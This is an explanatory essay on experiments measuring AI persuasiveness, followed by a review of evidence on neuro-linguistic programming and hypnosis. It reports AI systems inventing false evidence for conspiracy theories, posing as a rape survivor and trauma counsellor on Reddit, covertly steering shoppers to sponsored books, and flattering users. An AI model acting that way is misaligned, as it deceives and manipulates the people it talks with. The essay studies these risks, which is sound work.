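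Liu and colleagues may still be right about their own quiz, which used an older model and gave people a choice of two answers. Chen, Chen and Li found that assertive words such as "certainly" were associated with slightly more success on ChangeMyView, but length had a much stronger association (an odds ratio of 1.46, compared with 1.07). So confident wording may help a little without explaining why AI systems beat experts.

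### Accurate and inaccurate claims

The number of claims may matter whether or not they are true. In the levers study, pushing models to be more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the expert contests, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about equally strongly. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only the accurate claims, the fit across the 13 groups worsened, with R² falling from 0.89 to 0.75.

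The people being persuaded hardly noticed inaccuracy. Their ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. An unconstrained AI system made a claim about every 23 seconds in a 14-minute conversation, which leaves little time to check any of them.

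A weakness of this evidence is that software did the fact-checking. If the software sometimes marked true claims as false and false ones as true, the two kinds would look more alike than they are. In an experiment, researchers can at least partly avoid this problem by telling an AI system to argue for something false.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued for or against it. An automated check classified 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

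| AI system | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When the AI could lie, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average, but it produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

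Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to promote theories by more than half but left its power to refute them about the same. Part of the drop came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory, often because the facts led it to argue against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the standard model's.

This drop is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Conversations contained about 12.0 relevant, checkable claims under the accuracy instruction and 12.6 without it, although these averages combine arguments for and against. The content of the claims must have mattered too. A likely reason is that little true evidence supports a false theory, so an AI system has weaker material when it isn't allowed to invent evidence. For a policy such as keeping the monarchy, there are plenty of true facts on both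 sides. That would explain why false claims gave no extra advantage in the political conversations but did help to promote conspiracy theories.

Accuracy also does not fully protect people. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points under the instruction by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, so a fact-checker who looked at each statement separately would find little to correct.

The paper's first title said that language models "can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies". The revised title adds the condition about truth. A new experiment with more recent models shows how much the effect depends on the developer. The researchers allowed four models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims in favour of the theories were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory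 it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

In the first experiment, a second conversation in which an AI system corrected the false claims reversed the damage, at least immediately, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction. This supports the objection by Wardle and her co-authors that the audience's view of the AI matters as well as the AI's arguments.

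### What the tie implies about wording

If AI systems had found unusually persuasive ways of phrasing things, they should have kept some of their advantage in 55-word messages. The experiment detected no remaining advantage, although the interval allows one of up to 1.6 points. The constrained systems also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, which should have helped them, so there is less reason to suspect that their phrasing gave them an additional advantage.

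In 71 per cent of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the persuadee's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were not detectably more persuasive than the ones in which they relied mainly on facts.

The tie is weaker evidence about techniques that need a lot of text. The constraint removed about four fifths of the words, so it would also have removed any effect of long repetition or a gradual build-up. In the analysis, that loss might then have looked like an effect of the missing claims.

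A larger limit is that the researchers told the models to inform people, not to look for wording that persuades without giving reasons. A model that could find such wording therefore had no instruction to use it. The reward model in the levers study came closer to searching for it, because it chose replies by their predicted effect, whatever the cause. But it could choose only among replies that a model had written under ordinary instructions.

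## What text experiments with paid volunteers leave out

In the expert contests, AI systems argued by text with strangers who earned about £12 an hour for taking part. Human persuaders rarely work under those conditions. A canvasser talks to people on their doorsteps, a fundraiser phones them at home, and a family doctor talks to patients who have trusted her for years, and none of them pays people to listen. Any of these differences could shrink the AI advantage, and researchers have studied some much better than others.

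### Speech and physical presence

No published contest seems to have set a modern language model against skilled human speakers face to face. The nearest equivalent is the 2019 stage debate in which Harish Natarajan beat Project Debater, a far weaker system than current ones.

Human persuaders would probably do better in speech. Over six typed replies, a debater wrote about 320 words and an AI system about 1,760. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater who talked for half of a 14-minute conversation would say about 1,050 words, more than three times as many as they typed. An AI system would need almost 12 minutes to read its replies aloud, leaving the other person little time to answer. If the AI systems won by making more claims, much of their advantage should disappear when both sides talk, but nobody has tested this. Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken and face-to-face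 persuasion to future research, and suggest that rapport and the persuader's standing may matter more there.

Two recent experiments had people talk aloud with an AI system about disputed questions, but neither included human persuaders for comparison. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 24 people spoke with GPT-5 for four exchanges, and it replied in a synthetic voice. Their views moved significantly further than those of a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so AI can still persuade people when they speak instead of typing. But participants could read a transcript while they listened, and the published totals imply a control group of only nine people. Groups this small cannot show whether speech works better or worse than text.

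In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger spoken experiment, in which 616 people discussed the merits of feminism with a language model. The model argued for one side or the other, or stayed neutral. Opinions moved in favour of feminism even when it stayed neutral. The model also flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. This is weaker evidence that sycophancy doesn't persuade people than it may seem, because few conversations lacked it and could serve as a comparison.

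Studies of human persuasion also provide less evidence than one might expect that a persuader's face and voice add to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. They also cite an experiment by Santoro and colleagues (2025), in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither result settles whether face and voice matter, because a recorded message cannot respond to its viewer, and the listening experiment changed how the persuader behaved, not whether the two people could see each other. A direct test would have the same persuaders argue the same issue by text, by phone and in person.

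#### Debt collection by phone

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines persuasion in a real setting, phone calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on consumer loans. Using a randomised experiment and a second method, the researchers found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones at getting people to repay. Handing borrowers over to a human six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones.

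These borrowers had not volunteered for a conversation, and the money was their own. That makes the finding valuable, but it does not overturn the results of the text contests. The paper dates from March 2025 and follows borrowers for a year, so the calls took place in early 2024 or before, when AI voices and language models were much worse. Collecting a debt also differs from arguing about policy. A borrower already knows that the payment is late, so 37 facts about it would probably not help. Feeling bound by a promise may matter more, and people perhaps take a promise to a person more seriously than one to a machine.

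### Trust and relationships

Much everyday persuasion happens between people who know each other. Hackenburg and colleagues say that a relationship can make a message unusually effective, citing a study of Americans who texted their friends before the 2018 midterm elections. A friend who asks "Have you voted yet?" offers no new facts. If the message works, it is because the recipient cares what the friend thinks, and an AI system cannot gain that kind of influence by writing more.

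A language model may not be able to borrow authority by citing experts. Moore and colleagues rated how much GPT-5 relied on logic, emotion and authority in its typed conversations. People changed their minds less when it relied more on authority, such as by reporting what a doctor had said. The same association appeared in data from 750 debates in an earlier GPT-4 experiment. The GPT-5 result is fragile, because it comes from 32 people and is only just statistically significant. A model may also cite authority more when its other arguments are failing, which could explain the association. A patient's own doctor has a different kind of authority, which the patient has had years to test.

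#### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested whether people are less persuaded by an AI when they are told it is one, as they might be if they distrust machines. In December 2024, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Claude told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human. The two versions together moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between them was 0.00. The margin of error was about 0.065 either way, so disclosure could have reduced the effect by at most around a fifth. Five weeks later there was still no detectable difference.

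This comparison depends on participants having believed the chatbot when it claimed to be human. If they didn't, both groups thought they were talking to a machine, and the comparison couldn't test the effect of the label. However, other research reached a similar result. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers who used ChatGPT to challenge false beliefs report little evidence that it persuaded people because it was an AI. They had wondered whether people were deferring to ChatGPT because it seemed objective, in which case the effect might disappear as public attitudes to AI changed.

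The label experiments compare an AI system with an anonymous person, who has no reputation to draw on either. They do not show how the system would do against a neighbour or a union leader whom members have followed for a decade. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business news site, similarly argues that in daily life who is speaking often matters more than what they say, and that experiments pay too little attention to group loyalty and hostility. No experiment described here has measured how large an advantage a known speaker has when arguing against a current AI system.

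### Who agrees to talk

A persuader needs someone who is willing to listen. Participants in the expert contests typically talked for 14 minutes, but they had joined a website to earn money from studies. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

Few people accepted when researchers at Yale advertised on Facebook, offering a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues report that 8,253 people saw the advertisement. Users wrote at least one message in 102 conversations, and two or more in 73 of them. Huxiu, relaying a news feature that *Science* published on 20 August 2026, gives the audience as 8,000 and says the dollar was for discussing politics with an AI, but Chen and colleagues do not say that the advertisement mentioned politics.

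Only about one person in 100 took up the offer. Most people scroll past most advertisements, so many of the others may never have considered it, and many may have suspected a scam. The figure measures how well one cheap advertisement recruited people for a chat. It is weak evidence of how people would react if a chatbot they already used brought up the subject.

#### Why reach can matter more than persuasiveness

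The effect of a campaign depends on three quantities:

*extra supporters = people reached × share who take part × effect on those who do*

A hypothetical campaign can reach a million voters. If it shows them all a video that raises support by 0.2 percentage points, it gains 2,000 supporters. If it instead invites them all to talk with a chatbot that raises support by 10 percentage points among those who use it, and 1 per cent accept, it gains 1,000. The chatbot is 50 times as persuasive per person but gains half as many supporters. To match the video, the campaign would have to double either the chatbot's persuasive effect or the share of voters who agree to talk to it.

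Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. For a real campaign, getting more people to open a chat may therefore matter more than making the chatbot more persuasive.

#### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video. Simon quotes almost the same range to explain why persuasion is now, in theory, very cheap.

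Recruiting someone and running a chatbot conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on where the researchers found participants. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so a campaign must pay for 20 conversations to gain one supporter. For the video, they reduced the same 5 points because viewers at home are less attentive than participants whom a survey requires to watch. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. At 5 cents per view, that gives $100 per supporter.

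The median expert answered 14 per cent, which would put the video's cost at about $7 per supporter and make the chatbot several times as expensive. Chen and colleagues made no similar reduction for the chatbot, although in the transcripts, people from the paid research website engaged with it more than people from the Meta advertisements did. They call the exercise a rough bound and acknowledge both assumptions. Newer chatbots have also done better against videos than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. Even so, their figures do not establish that a campaign would save money by switching to a chatbot.

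Another obstacle is that few people who see an advertisement for a chatbot would talk to it. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations of two or more messages and 57,000 votes. That could decide a very close election, but the estimate depends on people with no interest in chatbots responding at the same rate as the first 8,253.

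### Tests in ordinary settings

#### The covert experiment on Reddit

The best-known attempt to test AI persuasion on people who had not volunteered took place on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling users. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and condemned it, partly because the AI had posed as people with invented histories, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In a draft report, the researchers claimed that the AI comments had changed views three to six times as often as human ones. After protests, they said they would not publish the work.

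The claimed multiple deserves little weight. The draft did not go through peer review, and it compared the AI comments with whatever other users happened to write, some of which may have been careless or brief. An invented trauma counsellor also has an authority that an honest commenter may lack, so a fair comparison would have let the human writers lie too. People who post on this forum are also unusual because they have invited others to change their minds. Still, it seems solid that AI-written comments took part in a public forum for months and that some users credited them with changing their views.

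#### Shopping with a chatbot

Shoppers who ask a chatbot for advice start the conversation themselves, so an advertiser does not have to persuade them to have one. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

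| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

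If people had chosen at random, the figure would have been 20 per cent. The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, because both groups used the same chat window with the sponsored books in the same position. The difference of 34 percentage points therefore comes from what the chatbot wrote. The sponsored books were also selected at random, so they were no better on average than the rest.

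Only 22 per cent of participants reported any bias when the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and 15 per cent did when it also had instructions to hide its aim. However, participants chose fewer sponsored books when the chatbot hid its aim. The labels and warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The margin of error includes both no reduction and a reduction of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the participants who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

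The low stakes explain part of this large effect. About two thirds of participants swapped their book for $1 when given the chance, so most cannot have cared much which one they had picked, and people are easy to steer between things they barely distinguish. Those the chatbot had persuaded were no keener to swap than the others, although about 5 in 100 changed to the cash once they learned which books were sponsored. The experiment shows that a persuasive chatbot beats a list of search results, but it did not include a human salesperson, and a good bookseller might do just as well.

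#### Political text messages

Campaigns are already using AI to talk with voters. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, December 2023) describes "Ashley", an AI phone caller used by a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania. Ashley answered questions about the candidate's positions accurately but gave false information when a test conversation moved to other subjects.

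By the 2026 midterm campaign, companies were selling the same idea for text messages. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. Another, Vector Political, reported sending 2.5 million texts and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Chen and colleagues got a similar rate from their advertisement.

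These figures come from the sellers and measure replies rather than votes. Vector Political says 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which would be long enough for an argument. But Convos tells campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, and its chief executive says the era of the long political text is over. Writing at length helped AI systems beat the debaters, and messages this short would remove that advantage. A texting bot may be more like the AI systems that only tied with coached debaters after being slowed down and limited to shorter messages, though a campaign's alternative is usually a volunteer or no one at all, rather than a coached debater.

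Campaigns in California and North Dakota must say in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant. If the experiments with labels are a guide, the disclosure will not make the arguments much less persuasive to people who read on. It might still make fewer people reply, but those experiments could not detect this because their participants had already agreed to take part.

### Whether cheap, repeated conversations change the sum

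Simon argues against alarm because he expects these obstacles to limit both harmful and beneficial uses of AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He calls persuasiveness the easy part compared with winning attention and changing settled views. According to Huxiu, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan similarly warns that new communication technologies have regularly caused alarm that later proved exaggerated.

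The evidence from advertisements and text messages supports Simon where a campaign has to find its own audience, but it is less reassuring about chatbots that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Suppose that 300,000 of the million voters in the invented campaign already ask a chatbot for news and advice, and that a slight slant in its answers raises support among them by 1 percentage point. That would produce 3,000 extra supporters, more than either the video or the far more persuasive chatbot that very few voters agreed to use.

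Everyday chatbot answers contain much that looks like persuasion. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked for information or advice. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63 per cent of popular human answers on Reddit. Their list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so a clear explanation or a kind word would count. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

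The effects of repeated conversations do not necessarily accumulate. The effects of single conversations had mostly faded after five to ten months. A weekly chat might renew them, or it might teach people to discount what they read, as quiz takers did after catching Claude in wrong answers. A user who hears one side from a chatbot may also hear the other from a colleague. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this, in which one group talks to a slanted chatbot for months and another talks to a neutral one.

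If small effects accumulate, the companies that run popular chatbots would have more influence than the campaigns that hire them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These companies would not need to pay for advertisements to reach people, because their users come back on their own.

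## Neuro-linguistic programming and hypnosis

The experiments described so far tested persuasion by arguments, facts and appeals to emotion. Neurolinguistic hacking would bypass all of these. The idea is best known from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992). People who think it could be real point to hypnosis and to neuro-linguistic programming, a commercial system of communication techniques.

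### Neurolinguistic hacking in Snow Crash

The novel's hero, a hacker called Hiro, asks a library program about Sumerian myths. In one of them, the god Enki pronounces a *nam-shub*, a speech with magical force, and people who had shared a single language stop understanding one another. A researcher named Lagos believed that Enki was a real person, and that his speech was a "neurolinguistic virus" that spread through the population and left people unable to process Sumerian.

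Lagos's account of how a speech could do this has four steps.

1. A newborn brain can take in any language.
2. Learning a first language shapes the brain permanently, as an engineer burns software into a memory chip that accepts it only once.
3. Sumerian speakers therefore had similar brains, which differed from everyone else's today.
4. Someone who understood the connection between language and the brain could compose speech that controlled both brain and body, as a programmer controls a computer by writing in its machine language.

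Some of this is true in a weak sense, since hearing a sentence changes activity in the brain and remembering it leaves a physical trace. But for neurolinguistic hacking to work, the same words would have to produce the same specific change in different people, whatever they thought of what they heard. A hacker can attack a million computers with one program because they run identical software, whereas brains develop separately, and each listener has different memories and associations, even for common words.

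The words would also have to work as instructions. Malicious text can take over a badly written program because the program runs part of the text as commands. A brain would need a similar fault that took effect before the listener had understood the sentence and decided whether to believe it. Nobody has demonstrated a fault that lets a speaker choose what a listener will believe or do.

The comparison with a memory chip counts against Lagos's theory. Hiro explains that nobody can write to such a chip twice, so if learning Sumerian had permanently fixed people's brains, a later speech should not have been able to rewrite them. Real brains are less rigid, since adults can learn new languages, but this usually takes years of practice rather than one speech.

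### What neuro-linguistic programming claims

Neuro-linguistic programming sounds like a working version of this idea, but its founders, Richard Bandler and John Grinder, set out to copy good therapists rather than to decode the brain. They did borrow vocabulary from Noam Chomsky, the linguist whose theory Lagos adapts. *A Review of Research Findings on Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (Witkowski, 2012) describes how they watched three well-known therapists at work in the 1970s, looked for patterns in what the therapists said and did, and taught those patterns to others. Bandler and Grinder claimed that their methods could cure a phobia in less than an hour, and that one session combined with hypnosis could cure a cold.

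Four of their ideas matter for persuasion, and each implies a prediction that researchers can test.

- People think mainly in one preferred sense. Someone who says "I see what you mean" supposedly thinks in pictures, and someone who says "that rings a bell" in sounds. If so, different methods of identifying a person's preferred sense should agree, and they should give the same answer a month later.
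- Eye movements reveal which sense a person is using. People should look up when they picture something, sideways when they imagine a sound, and down to the right when they think of a physical feeling.
- Matching a listener's verbs makes a speaker more effective. A client who says "I can't see a way out" should respond better to "let's look at it together" than to "let's talk it through".
- Speakers can hide commands inside harmless sentences. The car dealer in the earlier example might say "some people *sign today* and some prefer to wait", with a slight change of tone on two of the words. More customers should then sign than if the dealer had used an even tone.

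Bandler and Grinder did not run these tests. According to Witkowski, they thought them unnecessary and went straight from observing therapists to teaching their methods. Other researchers began testing the claims in the 1980s.

### What the tests found

Witkowski reports two reviews by Christopher Sharpley. The first, in 1984, covered 15 studies of the preferred sense. Sharpley concluded that neither eye movements nor people's own reports could identify it. He also doubted that it existed, since a person's choice of verbs might only reflect how they were speaking at the time. His second review, in 1987, covered 44 studies, including unpublished dissertations. To find later work, Witkowski searched two databases, one run by supporters of neuro-linguistic programming, and found 401 publications. Only 21 were sufficiently sound experiments or observational studies that earlier reviews had not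 covered.

| Review | Studies | Supportive | Partly supportive | Not supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpley (1987) | 44 | 6 | 11 | 27 |
| Witkowski, basic claims | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Witkowski, usefulness of the techniques | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Witkowski's earlier count, *Thirty-Five Years of Research on Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (2010), had a similar result. *Neuro-linguistic-programming* (Passmore and Rowson, 2019) reports its figures as 18 per cent supportive, 55 per cent unsupportive and 27 per cent uncertain. A supporter of neuro-linguistic programming later complained that Witkowski had not disclosed his share in a training company with a different approach. That would be a reason to check his judgements, but Sharpley had found much the same proportions more than 20 years earlier.

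Counting studies is crude and less informative than examining the individual tests, because a study of 20 people counts as much as one of 190. A small study can also miss a real effect and be counted as "not supportive". But researchers are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, so the published record probably makes the techniques look more effective than they are.

#### Eye movements

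Eight of Witkowski's 21 studies tested whether eye movements reveal how someone is thinking, and seven found no support for it. The largest involved 190 psychology and counselling students, whose eye movements were unrelated to the kind of question they were answering. The exception was a study of 48 students who concentrated on a single thought while a camera recorded their eyes. Observers who watched the silent recordings could tell when students were thinking of pictures or sounds, but not physical feelings. In another study, each of eight people had their own pattern. If that is typical, practitioners would have to learn each client's pattern instead of relying on the standard chart.

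According to a popular extension of the theory, people look up to their right when they lie because they are making up a picture instead of remembering one. Passmore and Rowson describe three studies of this claim that Richard Wiseman and colleagues published in 2012. In the first, the eye movements of people who were lying or telling the truth did not fit the predicted pattern. In the second, people who had learned the rule did no better in a lie-detection test than people who had not. The third used recordings of real press conferences and again found no difference between liars and truth-tellers. The claim is doubtful even if the original chart is right, because a liar may remember a rehearsed story, and an honest witness may have to imagine how a room looked from the other side.

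In a newer test, from 2013, a researcher named Ahmed asked 33 business students in Abu Dhabi six questions, such as whether they remembered the house they grew up in. For every type of question except remembering a picture, fewer than half looked in the predicted direction. This refutes the claim that a practitioner can reliably read a client's thoughts from their eyes, but it doesn't rule out a weaker connection. With six possible directions, a random guess would be right only about 17 per cent of the time, so a figure of 40 per cent, for example, would still suggest some connection. The case against the eye-movement claim depends more on the earlier studies and on Wiseman's.

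#### Matching and persuasion

The evidence on matching a listener's language is more mixed. In a randomised study of 20 people, those whose interviewer used their own kind of language rated the interviewer as more empathetic than those whose interviewer used a different kind. A study of 99 students found weak evidence that matching helped listeners understand a speaker. In a study of 60 students, tailoring hypnotic instructions to the listener's preferred sense did not produce deeper hypnosis.

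Even the positive results can be explained without a preferred sense. People may like hearing their own words because it shows that the other person was listening. In his first review, Sharpley similarly argued that matching itself was a simpler explanation than the unproven theory behind it. To test this, some interviewers could repeat a client's exact words while others use new words that refer to the same sense. If only repetition worked, the theory would not be needed to explain the results. Even if matching makes people feel understood, that doesn't mean it persuades them. In the video experiment by Santoro and colleagues mentioned earlier, skilled listening did not make conversations more persuasive.

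Witkowski includes one study that tested persuasion directly. In 1986, Dixon and colleagues gave 98 students a message based on neuro-linguistic programming, a direct message or a placebo. Witkowski reports that neuro-linguistic programming had no benefit for attitudes or behaviour, and that the direct message was the most persuasive. This fits the evidence from the AI contests, in which facts did better than more elaborate strategies at changing attitudes.

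None of his 21 studies seems to have isolated hidden commands, the part of the system closest to neurolinguistic hacking. The claim is therefore untested rather than refuted, at least in these studies. It would be easy to test, and its supporters have had time to do so during half a century of courses.

#### Official and professional reviews

In the 1980s the US Army asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to examine such methods. The council's report, *Enhancing Human Performance* (1988), reviewed existing research on a range of techniques, some of them paranormal. The committee consisted of 14 psychologists, educators and training specialists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exotic Ways to Learn Doubted by U. S. Study*. Swets and Bjork (1990), who were both involved, summarise the review in *Enhancing Human Performance* and report little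 or no scientific evidence that neuro-linguistic programming works "in interpersonal influence", the use most relevant here. A follow-up report by the National Research Council (1991) notes that the Army then became less interested in training its officers in it.

Later reviews mostly concern therapy and teaching. Passmore and Rowson describe a 2012 review of health research by Sturt and colleagues, who screened 1,459 studies, found only about ten that went beyond description, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend neuro-linguistic programming for any health problem. British health service organisations had nevertheless spent about £800,000 on it in three years. A 2011 review of 111 studies in education was more favourable, but it included individual case studies and self-reports, and few of the papers had been peer-reviewed.

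Passmore and Rowson conclude that research gives little support to the practices unique to neuro-linguistic programming. They wrote the case against it for a journal that had also commissioned a case in favour, so their paper is not a neutral summary. Limiting the conclusion to unique practices is still useful because courses also teach ordinary skills such as asking open questions. If sales staff improve after a course, the reason may be those skills, or two days spent practising conversation.

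### Whether the tests missed the practitioners' skill

Supporters reply that researchers tested the techniques badly. In 1985, Einspruch and Forman argued that 39 studies contained methodological errors and that the researchers did not properly understand neuro-linguistic programming. A common complaint was that the people applying the techniques had no training in them. The dispute continued for decades. In a 2008 publication of ASKE, a British sceptics' association, Michael Heap described how a practitioner had challenged his reviews from the 1980s. The largest of these reviews covered 63 studies and reached conclusions much like Sharpley's.

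The objection is reasonable when it concerns techniques, because a beginner's poor results don't show that a technique is ineffective. A student who has read a script about matching verbs may sound stilted, while a practitioner with ten years' experience may match them so smoothly that the client never notices. Some of the studies were also very small or came from student dissertations, so experts may well have found real faults in them.

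But the objection does not work as a defense of the claims about how people think. If everyone has a preferred sense and their eye movements reveal it, this should be true whether or not a trained practitioner is in the room. A researcher can film where people look and compare the recording with the questions they were asked. Skill matters only if practitioners notice something that this comparison misses. In that case, they should be able to watch the recordings and identify each person's preferred sense more often than chance, without knowing the answers.

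The appeal to rare skill also conflicts with Bandler and Grinder's claim to have extracted the methods of exceptional therapists in a form that other people could learn. If the techniques work only for people with exceptional talent, the talent may explain the results. A fair trial would randomly assign clients to experienced practitioners or to equally experienced persuaders who do not use the techniques, and would give both groups the same time and information.

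The studies that supporters can cite do not have this design. In one, 106 therapy clients improved more with neuro-linguistic programming than without any treatment. This shows that the therapy, which included hours with an attentive person, was better than nothing, but not that the special techniques contributed. Roderique-Davies's *Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (2009), a critical review whose subtitle calls the system "cargo cult psychology", argues that it has never produced evidence that it works. Supporters are right that failed tests by untrained people leave room for doubt. But the people selling a technique must show that it works, and they have had practitioners available for such a trial since the 1970s.

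### What hypnotic suggestion can do

Hypnosis has much better evidence than neuro-linguistic programming. A session usually begins with an induction, in which the hypnotist asks someone to relax and concentrate. The hypnotist then makes suggestions, which are statements meant to produce an experience or action that feels involuntary. For example, the hypnotist might say "Your arm is getting lighter and is beginning to float up" instead of "Please raise your arm." Some people who hear this suggestion feel their arm rise by itself.

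People differ greatly in how they respond to hypnosis. Psychologists measure this by giving a person a standard set of suggestions, typically 12, and counting how many take effect. Roughly 10 to 15 per cent of people respond to most of them, a similar share respond to hardly any, and the rest are in between. These differences are stable over time. When Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo retested 50 former students after 25 years, the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.71, about as high as for many personality tests. Hypnosis therefore doesn't work like a universal code for the brain, because its success depends heavily on who the listener is.

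Hypnosis can have large effects on suggestible people. A 2019 review by Thompson and colleagues of 85 controlled experiments on pain found that direct suggestions of pain relief reduced pain by 42 per cent in highly suggestible people and by 29 per cent in those of medium suggestibility. Those with low suggestibility benefited little. However, these results rely on pain ratings, and someone who wants to please the hypnotist can report less pain than they feel.

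#### Suggestion and the Stroop task

Amir Raz and colleagues avoided this problem in a well-known 2002 experiment by using the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and ignore its meaning. Naming the colour takes longer when the word "red" appears in blue letters, because skilled readers can hardly help reading it. Telling people to ignore the word usually does not remove the delay. Pretending does not help either, because people cannot fake responding faster than they are able to.

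The researchers hypnotized 16 highly suggestible people and 16 less suggestible ones, and told them that the words on the screen would later look like meaningless symbols from a foreign language they didn't know. Participants did the task after the hypnosis had ended. The delay caused by conflicting words disappeared in the highly suggestible group, but the suggestion made no significant difference in the less suggestible group.

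People could cheat by blurring their vision so that they saw the colour but couldn't read the letters. Raz and colleagues tested this in 2003 by using eye drops that prevent the eyes from changing focus, and the suggestion still worked. In a brain-imaging study two years later, the suggestion reduced activity in a region that normally responds to conflict between the word and the colour. The suggestion had therefore changed how people performed the task, not just how they described it.

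Later studies have confirmed that the suggestion reduces the delay, but they make the effect look less strange. In 2006, Raz and colleagues found that the suggestion helped highly suggestible people even without a hypnotic induction. Augustinova and Ferrand then tested words that are only associated with a colour, such as "sky" in green letters. The suggestion did not remove the delay caused by those words, so participants must still have understood them. In 2021, Parris, Hasshim and Dienes measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, and concluded that the suggestion gets people to exert more control over their attention.

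Highly suggestible people thus seem to use an ability they already have, even if it does not feel like effort. They have also agreed to take part and know what the hypnotist wants them to experience. Hypnosis uses words to produce a real effect without giving reasons, and in that respect it is closer to a special mechanism than anything in neuro-linguistic programming. But it depends on the listener's trust, expectation and cooperation, which the victims of Enki's speech did not have to provide.

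#### Suggested memories

A 1983 experiment by Laurence and Perry is more relevant to beliefs than delayed reactions to coloured words are. They hypnotised 27 highly suggestible people and suggested that loud noises had woken them during a particular night of the previous week. Afterwards, 13 of the 27 said that this had really happened, though each had earlier reported no such thing.

This shows that people can change a belief about their own lives after hypnosis, which is one reason courts distrust memories that witnesses recover under hypnosis. But the experiment had no comparison group that received the same suggestion without hypnosis, so it does not show that hypnosis was necessary. Misleading questions can also give people false memories in an ordinary interview. The suggested event was also trivial and plausible, and a person who half remembers a bad night can accept a noise much more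 easily than a new view on immigration.

### Whether hypnosis can compel people

If hypnosis could make people act against their will, it would come much closer to neurolinguistic hacking. Early experiments seemed to show that it could remove people's ability to refuse. Hypnotised people reached for a dangerous snake or threw acid at someone when told to, while people who were not hypnotised mostly refused even to touch the snake.

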